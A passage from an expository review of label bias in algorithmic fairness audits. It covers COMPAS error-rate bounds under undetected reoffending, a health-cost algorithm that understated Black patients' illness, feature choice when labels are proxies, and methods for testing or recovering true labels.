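ProPublica's finding holds up well. In every row, white defendants have lower true and false positive rates than Black defendants. No amount of hidden offending among white defendants could close the gap in true positive rates. The white rate would reach its maximum of 65 per cent if every white defendant with a high score and no arrest had reoffended undetected and no other white defendant had. The false positive rates could be equal only if about 29 per cent of all white defendants had reoffended undetected and all of them had low scores.

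Hidden offending could easily widen both gaps. This happens if between 23 and 52 per cent of the hidden reoffenders had high scores, a range that includes the share among white defendants in general. This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates merely reflect unequal rates of reoffending. If the two races reoffended at the same rate and policing caused the difference in arrests, the error rates would probably be even less equal.

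The findings in COMPAS's favour are much more fragile. Northpointe and others argued that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues found that this might no longer hold for actual reoffending if 4 per cent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders. At 7 per cent, the score would fail their regression test of calibration whichever defendants those were. Another test compares the two races at each of the ten score levels. Twenty hidden reoffenders were enough for the score to fail that test if they all had a score of 8. It took 30 when the researchers limited how concentrated the errors could be.

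Northpointe had also pointed out that COMPAS ranks defendants by risk about equally well in both groups. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. It is about 0.69 for both races. With α at 5 per cent, the AUC for white defendants could be between 0.63 and 0.76. With α at 12 per cent, it could be between 0.51, hardly better than random ranking, and 0.84.

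Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records and found that it overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders. The score could still have been calibrated for actual reoffending if 6.9 per cent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and were spread across the scores in a particular way. An agency that lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest data might therefore build a difference in policing into the tool.

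All these results depend on the records for Black defendants being right. If the police also miss many Black reoffenders with low scores, the true positive rate for Black defendants is below 72 per cent and the gap could be smaller than it looks. The method is best suited to conditional questions, such as how much more offending by white defendants the police would have to miss before a stated conclusion failed, but it can't be used to estimate how much they actually miss.

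### When proxies and selection occur together

The COMPAS data also leave out people who stayed in jail and had no chance to reoffend. Coston (2026) warns in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that results from the remaining defendants may not apply to everyone the tool is meant to assess. Even with perfect arrest records, an auditor would face the same selective labels problem as in the bail data.

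Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, developed a method that can handle both problems at once. It has three steps:

1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. For a proxy label, the graph might show that a person's race and other characteristics affect both whether they reoffend and whether the record is right.
2. Set a limit on each problem, such as at most 5 per cent of labels being wrong and at most 5 per cent of the population being missing from the data.
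3. Have a computer search every pattern of errors that fits the graph, the data and the limits, and report the highest and lowest values of the metric.

The search is manageable because group, decision and label each take only a few values, so any causal model that fits the graph reduces to a finite list of probabilities. The analyst doesn't have to derive new formulas for each combination of assumptions. If the search stops before finding the exact extremes, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid.

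Fawkes and colleagues first reproduced the earlier COMPAS ranges, then changed the assumptions. In one version, all the errors were false records against people who had not reoffended. In another, errors depended on race and actual reoffending but not on a person's other characteristics. The second assumption fixes the true positive rate at a single value and narrows the other ranges considerably, for the same reason that uniform detection gave the right true positive rate in the example above. The researchers warn that such an assumption, if unrealistic, gives a false sense of security. They advise starting with as few assumptions as possible to see which assumptions produce the result.

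One model was trained to satisfy equalised odds on Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting income. With up to 5 per cent of labels wrong and up to 5 per cent of people missing at the same time, the upper bound on the model's equalised odds gap reached the highest value the metric can take.

Such small limits on label errors can still allow large changes in error rates, because these rates are often calculated from small groups. Suppose a minority makes up 10 per cent of the data, a fifth of its members have label 1, and the model selects half of those. The minority's true positives are then only 1 per cent of the data. If the labels of all these true positives were wrong, the minority's true positive rate would fall from 50 per cent to zero, with only a fifth of the permitted label errors.

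Fawkes and colleagues repeated the analysis on 14 standard fairness datasets and also checked for a third problem, company policies that change the outcome (such as the interest rate on a loan). Every dataset had at least one of the three problems, and about 60 per cent had all three.

| Metric | How well it withstood the problems |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Best |
| Equal true positive rates, or equal false positive rates | Worse |
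| Equalised odds | Worse than either rate alone, since it takes the larger gap |
| Predictive parity | Worst |

Demographic parity does well because it uses no labels, but without them it can't detect when a tool is less accurate for one group.

The result for predictive parity is more surprising, because precision was the easiest label-based measure to obtain when labels were missing rather than wrong. The COMPAS formulas suggest why wrong labels affect it so much. The denominator of precision is the number of people flagged, which stays fixed, so each hidden reoffender among them adds only to the numerator. In the true positive rate, the same person adds to both the numerator and the denominator, which makes the increase smaller. At α = 12 per cent, the range for white defendants is 35 points wide for precision and 23 for the true positive rate.

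These bounds describe the worst case, and the actual damage may be much smaller. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested how label bias affects equal opportunity in several datasets. On COMPAS and on Folktables, a collection of US census data, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. Label bias did more damage in datasets where the other features better predict a person's group, and removing some of those features could reduce the damage.

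### When an extra fact makes predictions worse

Analysts tend to give a model every available feature because removing features normally makes predictions less accurate. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that this practice can fail when the label is a proxy. An added feature may improve predictions of arrests while making predictions of crime worse.

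Suppose two people have four past arrests each. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where the police make an arrest for half of all offences, and the other lives where they make an arrest for a fifth. The first has therefore committed about 8 offences and the second about 20. Suppose also that people in this population average 10 offences wherever they live, and that each person's future offending is halfway between their past offending and that average.

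| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Past offences | 8 | 20 |
| Expected future offences | 9 | 15 |
| Expected future arrests | 4.5 | 3 |

A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. A judge who reads that prediction as a risk of crime will detain the first person, even though the second has the higher risk. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, which also misstates their relative risk of crime, but by less.

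The theorem compares a simple model with a fuller one that has extra features, both trained on the proxy. Error here means the average squared difference between a prediction and the true outcome:

error of fuller model − error of simple model ≥ −2 × C

C is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome among people who are alike on the simple model's features. If C is negative, the extra features push predictions in the wrong direction and the simple model is more accurate. The test is easier to apply when the fuller model is linear in a single added feature. That feature should be left out if, among otherwise similar people, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs, or if it is uncorrelated with the true outcome.

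An analyst can use the data to check how a feature relates to the proxy, but must assume how it relates to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knows who reoffended, the researchers simulated offences under a range of assumptions. The simple model predicted these offences better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest history. The model that included policing predicted them better if people arrested in those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

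The result also depends on the proxy's errors being systematic. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in their supplement that adding features never makes predictions worse on average if the proxy is the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to any feature. Leaving features out can therefore help only when the label has systematic errors, and an analyst has to know something about policing to tell whether it does.

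### Health spending in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use a commercial algorithm to decide whom to invite. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people need more expensive treatment.

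The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, so it looked fair when judged against spending. But because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient. Suppose care costs $2,500 a year per chronic condition for white patients and $2,000 for Black patients, and the programme invites everyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000. Even if every prediction were exactly right, a white patient would need four conditions to qualify and a Black patient would need five. An auditor who defined Y = 1 as costing at least $10,000 would find a true positive rate of 100 per cent in both groups. If Y = 1 meant having at least four conditions, the rate would still be 100 per cent for white patients but lower for Black patients, because the programme would leave out those with exactly four.

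Obermeyer and colleagues could make this comparison because they had patients' health records as well as their bills. At the same risk score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions and more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients, a disparity hidden by the proxy label. Correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

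Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their advice on features with a synthetic version of the same data. They built two models to predict future costs, one with 150 inputs and a simpler one that left out past spending and demographics, leaving 128. At every programme size they tried, the simpler model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. A health system that has only cost data can therefore limit the harm somewhat by choosing its inputs carefully, though predicting illness directly is the more obvious remedy.

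### Checking one proxy against others

Most organisations have several imperfect labels and cannot tell which is closest to the truth. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines what an auditor can learn by comparing them. It uses a fairness criterion called sufficiency, which is closely related to calibration and requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome regardless of group. The cost algorithm met this criterion for spending but not for illness.

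A proxy is unbiased, in the sense used here, if, once we know a person's true label, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict the proxy. A blood test would qualify if its result depended only on the disease. If a score violates sufficiency for even one unbiased proxy that results from the true label, it must also violate sufficiency for the true label. But a score that satisfies sufficiency for the proxy may still violate it for the true label, because the proxy may be too noisy to reveal a real disparity. We therefore need further assumptions to conclude that the score satisfies sufficiency for the true label.

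If the proxy is biased, a well-meant correction can do harm. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that fitting a separate model for each racial group may predict spending more accurately for both groups. But the separate models also reproduce more exactly the difference in spending between equally ill patients in the two groups, so they can introduce unfairness that a simpler model didn't have.

The auditor still has to decide which proxies are unbiased. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tries to guide that choice with a measure, AEq, that compares how a model learns from each group's data. Among patients a cost model rated high-risk, Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on this measure. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. However, lower-risk Black and white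 patients still differed significantly under every label tested.

Coston instead checks whether a score predicts something it shouldn't. An analyst names one or more acceptable proxies and a forbidden one, such as race. The method adjusts the score separately to fit each outcome, calculates each person's prediction error, and tests whether the errors are larger for the forbidden outcome. A score passes only if there is good evidence that they are larger. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

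In one test, a model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would have above-median grades in their first year. Coston compared how well it predicted race with how well it predicted those grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of students. This is partly because 93 per cent of the students were white, and a model that gave everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white would have a very small error for most of them. But the model also had a higher AUC for race (0.89) than for passing the bar (0.76) or first-year grades (0.63), the outcome it was trained on, and AUC doesn't depend on the groups' sizes in this way. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed the test.

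COMPAS failed too, though narrowly in the case of race.

| Outcome | AUC of the COMPAS score |
|---|---|
| Rearrest within two years | 0.70 |
| Being under 25 | 0.69 |
| Being Black | 0.68 |

The p-value for race was 0.0255, just above the cutoff of 0.025, and the p-value for age was far above it. The small number of defendants under 25 may have contributed to the age result, as the small number of non-white students did in the law school data. Coston concludes that there isn't enough evidence that the score measures more than youth. Even p-values well below the cutoff would not have shown that rearrest is a good stand-in for crime.

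### Whether a better label exists

The health case gives some reason for optimism that better data can fix a bad label. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, says that people who publish health data should flag any label that is a proxy and explain who chose it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true label for a small group of people if collecting it for everyone is too expensive. For crime, the best available option may be a narrower label, such as arrests for violent offences. These seem less distorted by policing than arrests in general, but there are fewer of them to learn from, and they leave out other offences a court may care about.

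Some researchers try to recover the true label mathematically. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, define the target as the decision a person deserves, given their actions, efforts or abilities. They treat the recorded decision as a faulty measurement of it. Their method relies on these assumptions:

- People with the same relevant qualifications are equally likely to deserve a favourable decision, whichever group they belong to.
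- Nobody in the disadvantaged group gets a favourable decision they don't deserve, and nobody in the advantaged group is denied one they do deserve.
- At least one qualification affects what people deserve but not how likely the decision-maker is to treat them unfairly.

As an invented example, suppose the qualification is a certificate, and an employer interviews 30 per cent of Black applicants who have it and 15 per cent of those who don't. Under the assumptions, Black applicants get interviews only if they deserve them, and discrimination denies interviews to the same fraction of deserving applicants whether or not they have the certificate. People with certificates must therefore be twice as likely to deserve an interview as people without them.

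The employer also rejects 32 per cent of white applicants with the certificate and 56 per cent of those without it. By the same reasoning, people without the certificate must be 1.75 times as likely not to deserve an interview. Both ratios hold only if 60 per cent of people with the certificate and 30 per cent of people without it deserve an interview. So the employer rejects half of the deserving Black applicants and interviews a fifth of the undeserving white ones.

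This answer is much more precise than the COMPAS ranges but rests on much stronger assumptions. If the employer discriminates less against Black applicants who have certificates, the calculation gives the wrong result. Zhang and colleagues provide a sensitivity analysis for such cases. They also note that the first assumption doesn't define what anyone deserves, since a coin toss would satisfy it. Someone has to choose the relevant qualifications. If a degree from an expensive university counts, the method will treat unequal access to it as part of what people deserve.

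Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, make a similar choice more openly. They start from datasets with little discrimination, treat their labels as those of a "fair world", and then lower the disadvantaged group's scores by a known amount. Models trained on the altered data and tested on the original labels showed no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although many researchers consider one unavoidable. This is good evidence that testing against biased labels can make a fairness correction appear to reduce accuracy when it doesn't. The result doesn't help an organisation decide whether its own labels are fair, and Legast and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion assumes the aim is to match the fairer labels.

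A more sceptical view is that some targets have no true value for better measurement to uncover. Fawkes and colleagues describe "employee quality" as many-sided and socially constructed, so no performance review, however unbiased, could measure it objectively. Coston argues that when a score keeps failing her test despite plenty of data, developers should reconsider the target, and perhaps whether to predict anything at all, before they adjust the model. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) offers a compromise for organisations that have to use a biased label. Someone still has to write a rubric, but the models then learn from interpretable features based on it, which limits how much of the label's bias they can pick up.

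Each view fits part of the problem. Spending was a poor measure of illness, and replacing it with health records was an improvement. But counting chronic conditions gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure, and the sickest patients may not be the ones extra care would help most. The tax agency faced a similar choice between counting overclaimed credits and counting all unpaid tax. More data would not settle these choices, because two hospitals with complete and accurate records could still disagree about which patients should count as Y = 1.
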